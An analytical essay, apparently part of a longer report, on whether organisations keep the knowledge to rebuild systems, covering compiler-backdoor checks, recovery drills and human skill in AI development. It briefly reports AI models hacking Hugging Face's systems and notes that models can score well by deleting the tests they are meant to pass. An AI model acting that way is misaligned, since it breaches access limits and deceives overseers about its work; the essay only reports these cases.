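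### Checking a compiler with another compiler

A reproducible build does not solve Thompson's problem, because two people who use the same altered compiler will get the same altered program. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. He credits the original idea to Henry Spencer, who never pursued it.

Suppose A is a compiler that was built with a copy of itself, and T is an independent compiler for the same language. The test has two steps:

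A's source, compiled with T → B

A's source, compiled with B → C

The tester then compares C with A's own binary. B should behave like A since both come from the same source, although their binaries will differ because T translates the source in its own way. A and B should therefore produce identical output when they compile A's source. If A's binary contains a hidden alteration of the kind Thompson described, C will lack it and so differ from A's binary.

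The test works only if A always gives the same output for the same input. T must be able to compile A's source, but it can be slow and lack many features. It could also contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt T as well to escape detection, and the tester can choose T after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extends the method to compilers built with a different compiler. He tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted.

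Developers have used the method on Mes, one of the steps in the Guix bootstrap. They compiled it with three major versions of GCC on three Linux distributions, and later with TinyCC, and got an identical result every time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the distributions share many components and three of the compilers were versions of GCC. Two weapons laboratories that rely on the same old test data have a similar weakness when they check each other's work.

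A match shows that reviewers can learn what A does by reading its source instead of studying its binary, but they still have to read the source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls to Microsoft's data-collection code into the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect this, because it checks only whether a compiler matches its source.

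### Passing without understanding

After Guix adopted the bootstrap, users could run the whole chain without knowing what hex1 or M2-Planet does. A successful run proves that the instructions are complete and the necessary files still exist. This check is useful because it exposes hidden dependencies. Nix, the tool that builds Nixpkgs, makes it stricter by blocking access to anything a package's instructions do not list, even if it is already on the computer.

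But a script whose author left ten years ago can pass the same test. Even if an automatic rebuild starts from source, the person running it needs little more knowledge than they would to restore a saved copy.

Malka and colleagues found that developers often make a build reproducible without intending to. They examined 100 randomly chosen changes that had made a Nixpkgs package reproducible. They found no mention of reproducibility in 93 cases, and 76 of the changes were routine updates. The developers may have known more than they wrote down, but most of these packages probably became reproducible because someone outside Nixpkgs had changed the software.

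A failed rebuild requires more understanding than a successful one. In June 2020 the share of reproducible Python packages in Nixpkgs fell to 6%. The researchers later used an automatic search of the recorded changes to find the one that had fixed the problem, which led them to an update of pip, Python's installation tool. Somebody still had to work out why the update had altered the packages. The team remaking Fogbank could not search this way because too much had changed at once.

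Creating the Guix bootstrap took far more knowledge than running it. GNU developers had put much of the idea into practice in the early 1990s, but GNU Guix reports that much of that practice had since been forgotten. The old source code had survived, but the bootstrappers had to rediscover which old versions could still build one another and where they needed something new. They applied 31 patches to TinyCC and wrote new programs for the missing stages before it. Nieuwenhuizen (2021) announced a first working version in *wip-full-source-bootstrap* in January 2021, but Guix did not adopt the bootstrap until more than two years later.

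The RISC-V work is better evidence that the developers understood the chain than another successful run on a PC would be. The existing chain did not work on the new processor, so they had to know what each step needed and adapt it.

Very few people seem to have this knowledge. Guix credits Jeremiah Orians with the package that covers the steps from hex0 to M2-Planet, and names only a handful of others who worked on the chain. It says the bootstrapping community grew from two people to around 100 in six years, but those figures count members of a chat channel, and following a discussion is much easier than repairing a compiler. If the main developers left, the script would probably keep working for some time. Their successors would find out how well they understood the script when a new processor or a new version of GCC broke it.

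## Why do recovery drills give false assurance?

An organisation can pass a recovery drill and still be unable to recover from a real emergency, usually because the drill left out whatever later fails, such as a network that every system shares or a backup that nobody has tried to use. A successful run of the Guix bootstrap can mislead in a similar way, because a user can complete it without understanding any of its steps.

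### The backups that GitLab never restored

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On the night of 31 January 2017, its main database stopped copying itself to a standby server. To fix this, an engineer tried to empty the standby's data folder but started emptying the main server's by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

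According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the nightly database backups did not help because the online storage meant to hold them was empty. The backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time it ran. It reported the errors by email, but the mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication.

GitLab had also not enabled disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient. It could not restore the data from the standby server either, because engineers had already wiped it during the repair.

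About six hours earlier, an engineer had happened to copy the database for an unrelated test. Staff restored that copy, which took about 18 hours because it was on slow disks. GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes instead of six. Maersk had similar luck when a power cut saved its directory.

Having several backups looks very safe on paper. If four methods each failed one time in five, independently of one another, they would all fail together only this often:

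0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or fewer than 2 times in 1,000

GitLab's recovery methods were not independent. It left disk snapshots off because it trusted the other backups, and its engineers wiped both the standby and the main server during the same repair.

A single attempt to restore GitLab's nightly backup would have shown that the storage was empty. GitLab found that nobody had tried because nobody was responsible for testing the procedure. It then planned to appoint an owner and automate restore tests.

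### The network that Facebook had never switched off

Facebook ran serious recovery drills for years before its worst known failure. According to Data Center Knowledge (2016), the idea came from Hurricane Sandy, which shut down many data centres on the US East Coast in 2012. In Facebook's "storm" drills, engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see what happens.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, staff had issued a command to check the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A checking tool should have blocked it but failed because of a bug.

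The failure then spread to Facebook's smaller sites, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its servers. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its own address, on the assumption that its connection is faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site stopped advertising at once and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers, although they were still running.

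Engineers could not connect remotely, even through a separate emergency network, and many of their repair tools had stopped working. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

Facebook had never run a storm drill that simulated the loss of its backbone. When engineers switched off one region, they presumably relied on the backbone to send its traffic elsewhere. Each successful drill therefore showed only that Facebook could lose a region while the backbone was working.

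The drills did help with the last stage of the recovery. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and bringing all users back at once could have overloaded the equipment. Staff had practised increasing the load gradually, and did so without another major failure. This is Facebook's own account. The company declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the faulty tool, so outsiders cannot judge whether ordinary testing should have caught the bug.

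Google found similar gaps by making a drill larger. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an article about the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), describes a simulated earthquake in which organisers shut down a California data centre. Some teams moved their services onto their office computers, but this did not work because the organisers had also disconnected the nearby headquarters. The loss of the data centre also disrupted the login system and locked most teams out of their computers. If the organisers had tested only one small service, the office computers might have looked like a good backup.

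### Ten-minute fire drills in Daejeon

The drills held at the government data centre in Daejeon were little like the fire that broke out there in September 2025. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings a year later. The centre's fire drills lasted about ten minutes on average and did not cover battery fires, according to 김수진 in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

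The centre knew that batteries were a hazard. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) explains that it decided to move its lithium batteries to the basement after a fire at another data centre in 2022, and that its own fire began during that work. The centre had also written instructions for battery fires in October 2024, but they stayed on one official's computer and never reached the staff. The instructions required staff to cut the power to the computer room and bring out waterproof sheets, but staff did neither when the fire started.

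In 2024 the centre also refused to let fire officials inspect its computer rooms, including the one that later burned. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official refused because the rooms were a security zone. Security may be a good reason to choose inspectors carefully, but it does not remove the need for an inspection. A refused inspection can also look harmless in the records because it leaves no failed result.

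Preparations for recovery were poor too. Only 54 of the centre's 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of these after the fire, 김수진 reports. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals:

237 ÷ 690 ≈ 34%

For some systems, the fire destroyed both the original data and the backup. Staff would have found this problem immediately if they had tried to restore a few systems while pretending that one room no longer existed.

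The centre's 2025 manual did not set recovery times for systems of different importance, so staff started with the most badly damaged rooms rather than the most important systems. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to recover, including ten that took more than four. The centre needed 95 days to recover everything.

### When the best people take the test

Organisers who want a drill to go well may choose their most capable staff for it. The USS Essex voyage had this limitation, because two expert navigators did the calculations.

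A drill's result can depend heavily on who takes part. In Google's first DiRT exercise, staff had to find the emergency communications plan and join the right conference call, and only one person did. If the organisers had invited only that person, they could have recorded a success. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google discovered that the conference line could hold only 40.

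Google deliberately excludes key staff, specialists and managers from some tests. In the earthquake drill, software for approving business decisions switched over correctly to another location. It was still useless because the only people who could give the important approvals, or authorise somebody else to give them, were at the disconnected headquarters.

### How little ten successes prove

Even a realistic drill is only one trial, and most organisations hold too few to estimate how often recovery would fail. Suppose a team passes ten independent drills in a row. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce ten passes 5% of the time is:

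1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, the team can therefore say only that its failure rate is no higher than about 26%. To reduce that limit to 5%, it would need 59 passes without a failure, or 59 years of annual drills. A power company that tests a black start unit every three years would take about 30 years to complete ten tests.

The calculation overstates the assurance that drills provide, because it assumes that the drills are independent and that the system does not change. Ten repetitions of the same script give much less information than ten different emergencies. A pass from five years ago may be weak evidence of what a team can do now if it has since replaced its software and half its staff.

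Testing the parts of a recovery separately can create a further illusion. Suppose a recovery has five necessary steps, each of which works 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all five work is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A manager would see each step pass 19 of every 20 tests, but a complete five-step recovery would fail almost one time in four if the steps failed independently. With 20 steps, it would succeed only 36% of the time. For five steps to work together 95% of the time, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

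Component tests are still worth doing because they need few resources, so teams can repeat them often. *Weathering the Unexpected* recommends testing single services continuously and using the large annual exercise for complicated failures that involve several systems and teams.

### Plans written to reassure

Some recovery plans are unrealistic because their main purpose is to reassure people. The sociologist Lee Clarke was studying plans for nuclear war when an Exxon tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and he then turned to plans for oil spills. In Valdez, where the Alaska oil pipeline ends, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Clarke recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that he told a former oil worker the industry's plans read like "fantasy documents". The phrase became the central idea of his book *Mission Improbable*.

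The oil industry claimed that it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons, or 200,000 barrels. Its documents also estimated what would happen to 4,000 barrels of spilled oil. Skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels from the water, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore:

(1,000 + 1,500) ÷ 4,000 = 62.5%

Clarke suggests calling a response successful if it recovers 20% of the oil, and says no response to an open-water spill had achieved even that. In his account, the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a large spill.

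Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, explains why organisations do this. A company that runs something dangerous has to convince regulators and the public that it can handle a disaster, even if nobody knows how. It therefore treats the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. An electricity company, for example, may base its plan for a nuclear accident on its experience of storms. Clarke argues that these plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protesters, and he does not think executives simply invent them to deceive people.

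Guillén mainly criticizes Clarke for not deciding whether fantasy documents merely fail to help or increase the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects they increase it. GitLab's experience supports him. The company left one kind of backup switched off because it trusted the others.

Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. A reasonable defence of unrealistic exercises is that they introduce people who will later have to work together and get them used to the procedures. Google's early tests were sometimes not very useful, but they persuaded teams to take part. Facebook's drills taught staff a skill they needed in an emergency nobody had rehearsed.

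Daejeon's drills are a good reason not to rely on this defence of weak exercises. They may have helped people find the exits, but they did not teach anyone how to respond to a battery fire. A weak exercise is easier to justify as a first attempt if the organisers correct what went wrong and make the next one harder.

### Do exercises improve performance?

This is hard to measure well because disasters are rare, and organisations that hold demanding drills may also have better equipment and managers. A convincing study would give an exercise to some randomly chosen teams and later surprise all of them, including those that had no exercise, with the same unfamiliar failure.

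The companies' own stories are weaker evidence. Google started DiRT in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, and its systems coped well with Hurricane Sandy six years later. Network Computing reports that its staff had difficulties. Some had flooded homes or no electricity, others did not know how to contact colleagues, and the incident managers received more questions than they could handle. In a later drill, organisers asked the managers many similar questions. This shows that Google used a real disaster to improve its drills, but it does not show how its systems would have performed without the earlier drills.

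Surveys suggest that many organisations are overconfident about recovery. TechTarget's *The data backup confidence gap* cites a 2025 survey by Unitrends, a backup company, in which more than 60% of organisations believed they could recover within hours but only 35% had done so. Unitrends benefits when customers worry about their backups, and the two percentages may not describe the same organisations.

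### What harder drills cost

A more demanding drill usually costs more and carries more risk. Advance notice, for example, makes a dangerous drill safer but less demanding, because staff have time to prepare. In 2016, Facebook announced its drills so widely that even the people who restocked the headquarters kitchens knew about them from signs on the walls (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

The company, now called Meta, has since started cutting power to entire data-centre regions without preparing them first. A region is 50 to 60 times the size of the units the company had normally tested. Engineers worked up to this by practising on new regions that were not yet in use and on copies of working ones, then moving to the smallest live regions and finally to large ones (Meta, 2026).

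The preparation revealed a fault in the software that starts and stops other services. When the power failed, its shutdown signals also shut down parts of the software itself, so some services never received their instructions. Meta also built a recovery kit in case the software needed one of its own services in order to start. But most earlier drills tested storage and databases, and in June 2026 Meta was still preparing to cut power to regions handling live user traffic.

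Netflix introduced real failures on a smaller scale with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live system, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss of any one machine. Shutting down single servers limits the possible damage, but it doesn't test whether the services would survive losing the network that connects them all.

Google's large exercises occupy hundreds of employees for several days, and they have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. To limit the damage, a central team monitors every test and can reverse it, and organisers may first try a new test on separate equipment. Organisers also excuse services they already know would fail, but count them as having failed. This is a sensible way to waive a dangerous test because it keeps the weakness on record.

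Excluding key people from a drill can lead the remaining staff to improvise in risky ways. In one Google drill, data centre staff had to buy diesel for their generators without the usual managers' approval. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. The drill exposed the missing knowledge, but an organisation would not want to depend on that workaround.

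Outside observers can notice problems that the organisers would rather overlook, as the independent inspectors did in the US Navy's ship-handling checks. The organisation has to give them access to sensitive places and information, which was the Daejeon centre's stated objection, and let them report a failure to somebody who can act on it.

Publishing failures helps other organisations, but it can expose employees to blame. GitLab streamed its 2017 recovery on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers at once and shared its working notes, which named the engineer who had deleted the data. The engineer had added the name and did not mind, but GitLab decided to remove names in future because others might object. If staff expect punishment for what a drill reveals, they have a reason to make the drill easy.

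### What regulators now require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It generally requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantial changes to systems that support critical functions. Except at the smallest firms, these tests must cover cyberattacks and switching to backup systems. Some firms, chosen by regulators, must also undergo a tougher test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

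A bank that restored its data every year would probably have caught a fault like GitLab's within 12 months. But DORA does not require staff to practise rebuilding a system without any saved copies, so a bank can comply without finding out whether anyone could do it.

South Korea drafted similar rules after the Daejeon fire. ZDNet Korea's *배일권 행안부 국장 "재난에도 멈추지 않는 AI 정부"* reports that every government system would need regular off-site backups and at least one realistic recovery drill a year. The most important systems would have to recover within an hour and the least important within three weeks. *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최호, 2026) reports that the government repeated the one-hour target on 2 October 2026.

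Three weeks is 504 hours, so the target is more than 500 times faster than the centre managed for 12 of its highest-priority systems. Spending on duplicate systems could close much of that gap. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the "lessons learned" documents written after disasters are often fantasy documents too, produced to prove that someone in authority has done something. New recovery targets could serve the same purpose. The yearly drills could show whether the Korean targets are realistic if staff have to recover real systems and someone outside the centre times the recovery.

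## What would have to be rebuilt in an AI stack, and who could do it now?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, so a company that loses one can recover it quickly from a saved copy. Making an equivalent model again is much harder because it requires the whole AI stack: the data pipelines, training code, cluster software, evaluation tools and serving software used to make and run a model. AI now writes much of that software, which raises the question of what people would need to know to rebuild each part.

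### From raw text to answers

The work starts with data. Developers collect web pages, books and program code, convert them to plain text, and filter out duplicates and spam. They normally keep the filtering code and a list of sources, but they are less likely to record why they chose the settings, for example that somebody read a few hundred rejected pages and decided the filter was too strict.

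A hidden dependency here could resemble the Fogbank impurity. Suppose the old conversion software failed to remove readers' comments below each article, and the model learned informal conversation from them. A team that rebuilt the pipeline with better software would get cleaner text but a model that was worse at informal conversation.

Models work with numbers, so a tokeniser cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number. It might cut "unhappy" into "un", number 412, and "happy", number 7,306. The common methods are public and the finished vocabulary is a small file, so building a tokeniser takes little tacit knowledge. But a tokeniser rebuilt from a slightly different sample of text could give number 412 to "ing", and the old weights would then treat every "ing" as "un". A team that still has the weights must restore the original file exactly.

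During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training code measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. The calculations run on graphics processors (GPUs), and low-level programs called kernels control how each GPU multiplies numbers and moves them through memory. A kernel's source code contains the version that worked, but seldom the alternatives that failed. Engineers also learn to tell from a graph of the error whether a training run is in trouble or will recover by itself, much as the TVA foreman could hear corrosion in a pipe.

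GPUs round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, if a machine keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 101

A new kernel or a different number of GPUs can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes how they are rounded, and these tiny differences grow over a long training run. Two runs of the same code can therefore produce different weights, so the bit-for-bit comparison used for reproducible builds is of little use. A team rebuilding a model has to compare its behavior with the original's, and a slightly worse result could be due to chance or a mistake.

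A large training run occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks. Scheduling software assigns the work to machines, and when one fails, recovery software restarts the run from the last saved state. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it was training its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs:

54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ one every 3.1 hours

In 2022 Meta also published the logbook of an earlier model, OPT-175B. Its engineers had to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. A logbook is unusually useful because it records what went wrong. A newcomer can read that the engineers made smaller adjustments to the weights when the error shot up, but would still have to learn when to do this.

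Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a hidden dependency in this part of the stack. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. The engineer presumably learned the cause but got less practice at diagnosing such failures.

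After learning from text, a model is trained in reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment has a task, such as repairing a program, and a way to score the result. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and scoring code are written down, but designers learn from experience how a model might get a good score without doing the work, for example by deleting the test it is supposed to pass. An environment may also depend on a website, an old software package, or an older AI model that marks the answers. If the company has retired that model, it can still run the environment with another one, but the replacement may score the same answers differently.

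Evaluation tools put the model through fixed sets of questions and tasks. Rerunning them is easy, but it is hard to know when to doubt a result, perhaps because a program the model needed had crashed. AI judges are probably a hidden dependency here too. For example, Anthropic has a Claude model decide whether each coding session with Claude succeeded. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A rebuilt judge that was slightly more lenient could raise the figure without any change in Claude's work.

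Serving software loads the weights onto GPUs and answers users. It groups their requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers, though most users would have thought the software was working properly. After its engineers rewrote the kernels so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

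That same month, Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults had been making some of Claude's answers worse since August. The faults were hard to trace because they caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the company's evaluations had missed the problems users reported. A team that rebuilt the serving software could introduce similar faults and still pass its own tests.

### How much of the work AI does

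Anthropic announced in June 2026 that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines of code that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically.

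People may therefore write much less than the remaining 20%. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed everything that was not attributed to Claude, each engineer would have been writing more by hand than before:

0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the 2024 amount

This is hard to believe, since Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work.

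Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September. The prospectus does not define "contribution", and it warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating figures.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the prospectus also puts the daily amount of code per engineer from July to September at more than 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes, reading 45 times as much code at the same pace would take 22.5 hours a day.

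Engineers are therefore unlikely to be reading most of the new code closely. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a separate measure of research work, using a scale from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the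 starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates with people) or higher, and none was at AL5.

Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure is now too old to compare with Anthropic's.

All these figures are self-reported, and they measure authorship rather than understanding. An engineer who typed every line of a program in 2023 may have forgotten how it works, while one who planned a program carefully and questioned Claude about it may know it well. Anthropic compiled its research index from Slack messages and other internal records, which may show who did a task but not who else could have done it.

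METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but this estimate is also very uncertain. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements.

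Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is good evidence that Anthropic still needs its researchers, but not that they could do the work without AI.

Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown where the work still depends on people. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

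### Staff who joined after the change

Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024, shortly before it released Claude Code, and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to Infobae. Even if nobody had left, the share who had worked there before AI began writing much of the code would be only:

940 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 18%

The figures cover all employees, not just engineers, and many of the newcomers must have built software elsewhere. But like the experienced people TVA hired, they could not have known the peculiarities of Anthropic's systems when they arrived. If they could not rebuild part of the stack by hand, many of them would be lacking a skill they had never learned rather than one they had lost.

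Anthropic is also hiring fewer early-career staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, reporting on a study by the company, says junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. Employees meanwhile spend more of their time supervising AI systems. Setting up, directing and overseeing these systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic therefore has fewer beginners to train, and its experienced staff have less of the hands-on work that beginners could learn from.

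Some Anthropic employees have noticed a change in themselves. One said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Anthropic published these comments from internal discussions with the employees' permission. The comments do not show how common such experiences are.

A survey would not settle this either. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high.

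METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic cited in a February risk report. It criticised the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer accurately on this subject. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that better measurements would be hard but possible. Employees who misjudge how much AI helps them will probably also misjudge how well they would do without it.

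### What people have rebuilt

Old models are now cheap to reproduce. In July 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy reproduced the company's 2019 model GPT-2 in 24 hours for about $672 of computing. He had much faster GPUs than the original team, a ready-made collection of filtered web text, and five years of other people's published research. His reproduction shows that experts can write working training code for a small model. It did not require keeping thousands of GPUs running, designing reinforcement-learning environments, or serving millions of users.

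The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so outsiders with enough GPUs can repeat much of the training process. But as with the Guix bootstrap, they could run most of it without understanding why it works.

AI can now do this kind of repetition. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

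PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because participants don't get the original code and have to write their own from the published paper. On three of the papers, researchers with machine-learning PhDs earned 41.4% of the marks after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 model earned 26.6%, though AI has improved a great deal since then. Even with a full description of the work, well-qualified people recovered less than half of what the benchmark required. However, they hadn't written the papers, and an AI company's own engineers would know much more about the system they had to rebuild.

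Anthropic has also compared people with AI on small parts of the work. In one test, the task is to make code that trains a small model run faster without changing the results. The company says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average.

In another experiment, two researchers and a group of AI agents each worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance they closed. The researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, and their computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

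These comparisons suggest that a company without AI would work far more slowly, but not that its staff would be helpless. A researcher who can speed up training code fourfold by hand understands that code, even if Claude can speed it up much more.

Human judgement also still seems to matter. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

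### When the AI is unavailable

A short outage of an AI service is weak evidence of what people can do without AI, unless something urgent breaks at the same time. The outage is a natural experiment, because it takes the tool away without warning, but an engineer whose assistant stops working for two hours can answer emails until it comes back.

An AI company could easily lose its model and a main tool for repairing it at the same time. If a fault in the serving software stops the model, the engineers also lose the assistant they would normally use to find the fault, much as Facebook's engineers lost many of their repair tools in 2021. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a separate copy of the model running for emergencies, but then it will not find out whether its engineers could manage without a model.

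A deliberate pause can last much longer, but it matters which activities the company stops. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI's engineers may still have had coding assistants during that pause.

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced a broader pause that also covered tool-using inference with its most capable models. Programming agents need tools to read files, edit them and run tests, so this pause could have affected daily engineering work much more. But staff may still have been able to use less capable models, which would make the pause a test of working with weaker AI. Even a sharp fall in merged code during the pause would be ambiguous, because engineers might have been unable to do the work themselves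 or might have saved it for later.

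## How should an unassisted rebuild test of an AI stack be designed?

Unlike an outage or a pause, a planned test lets organisers set the task, control what help people get and measure the result. Researchers have proposed several ways to check what people can do without AI, but the proposals described here mostly ask people to explain or diagnose a system rather than rebuild one.

### Published proposals

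*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for the staff of AI developers. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice and question them for about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For each important aspect of the work, someone in the group must be able to explain it. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly.

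If the group fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the staff understand it. Individuals face no penalty. The proposed pilot has 22 audits because, if one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 random audits have a good chance of catching at least one failure:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company.

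An audit is a good way to check many pieces of recent work, but people can explain only what they have noticed. The builders of the TEA laser, for example, gave visitors sincere explanations that left out important details. A rebuild is slower but can expose such omissions.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend periodic "tool-independent drills" for anyone who oversees AI. For software engineers, they suggest tasks such as diagnosing planted bugs without assistance. They think engineers can let some manual skills go, such as remembering the exact syntax of a programming language. A rebuild test should therefore allow reference manuals.

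*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes giving the same research tasks to people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. It warns that the results will depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, and that results from different years may be hard to compare.

Similar ideas have appeared outside AI development. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) suggests that defence and aerospace operators regularly take turns working without algorithms, and that their employers treat unaided performance as a measure of readiness, as they do the condition of equipment. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a manual fallback is fictional unless an organisation staffs it, practises it and keeps the necessary skills. Both works give reasons for testing people but report no results.

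An AI company could combine these proposals with the lessons of Fogbank, the Livermore experiment and the Navy's ship-handling checks. The resulting protocol would be untested, so the company should expect to revise it after the first attempt.

### What to rebuild

The organisers could ask a team to rebuild just one component, such as the software that restarts training after a machine fails. This test is cheap enough to repeat with several teams, and the organisers can pick a component the company could not do without. But everything around the component still works, so the test will miss problems in how the parts fit together.

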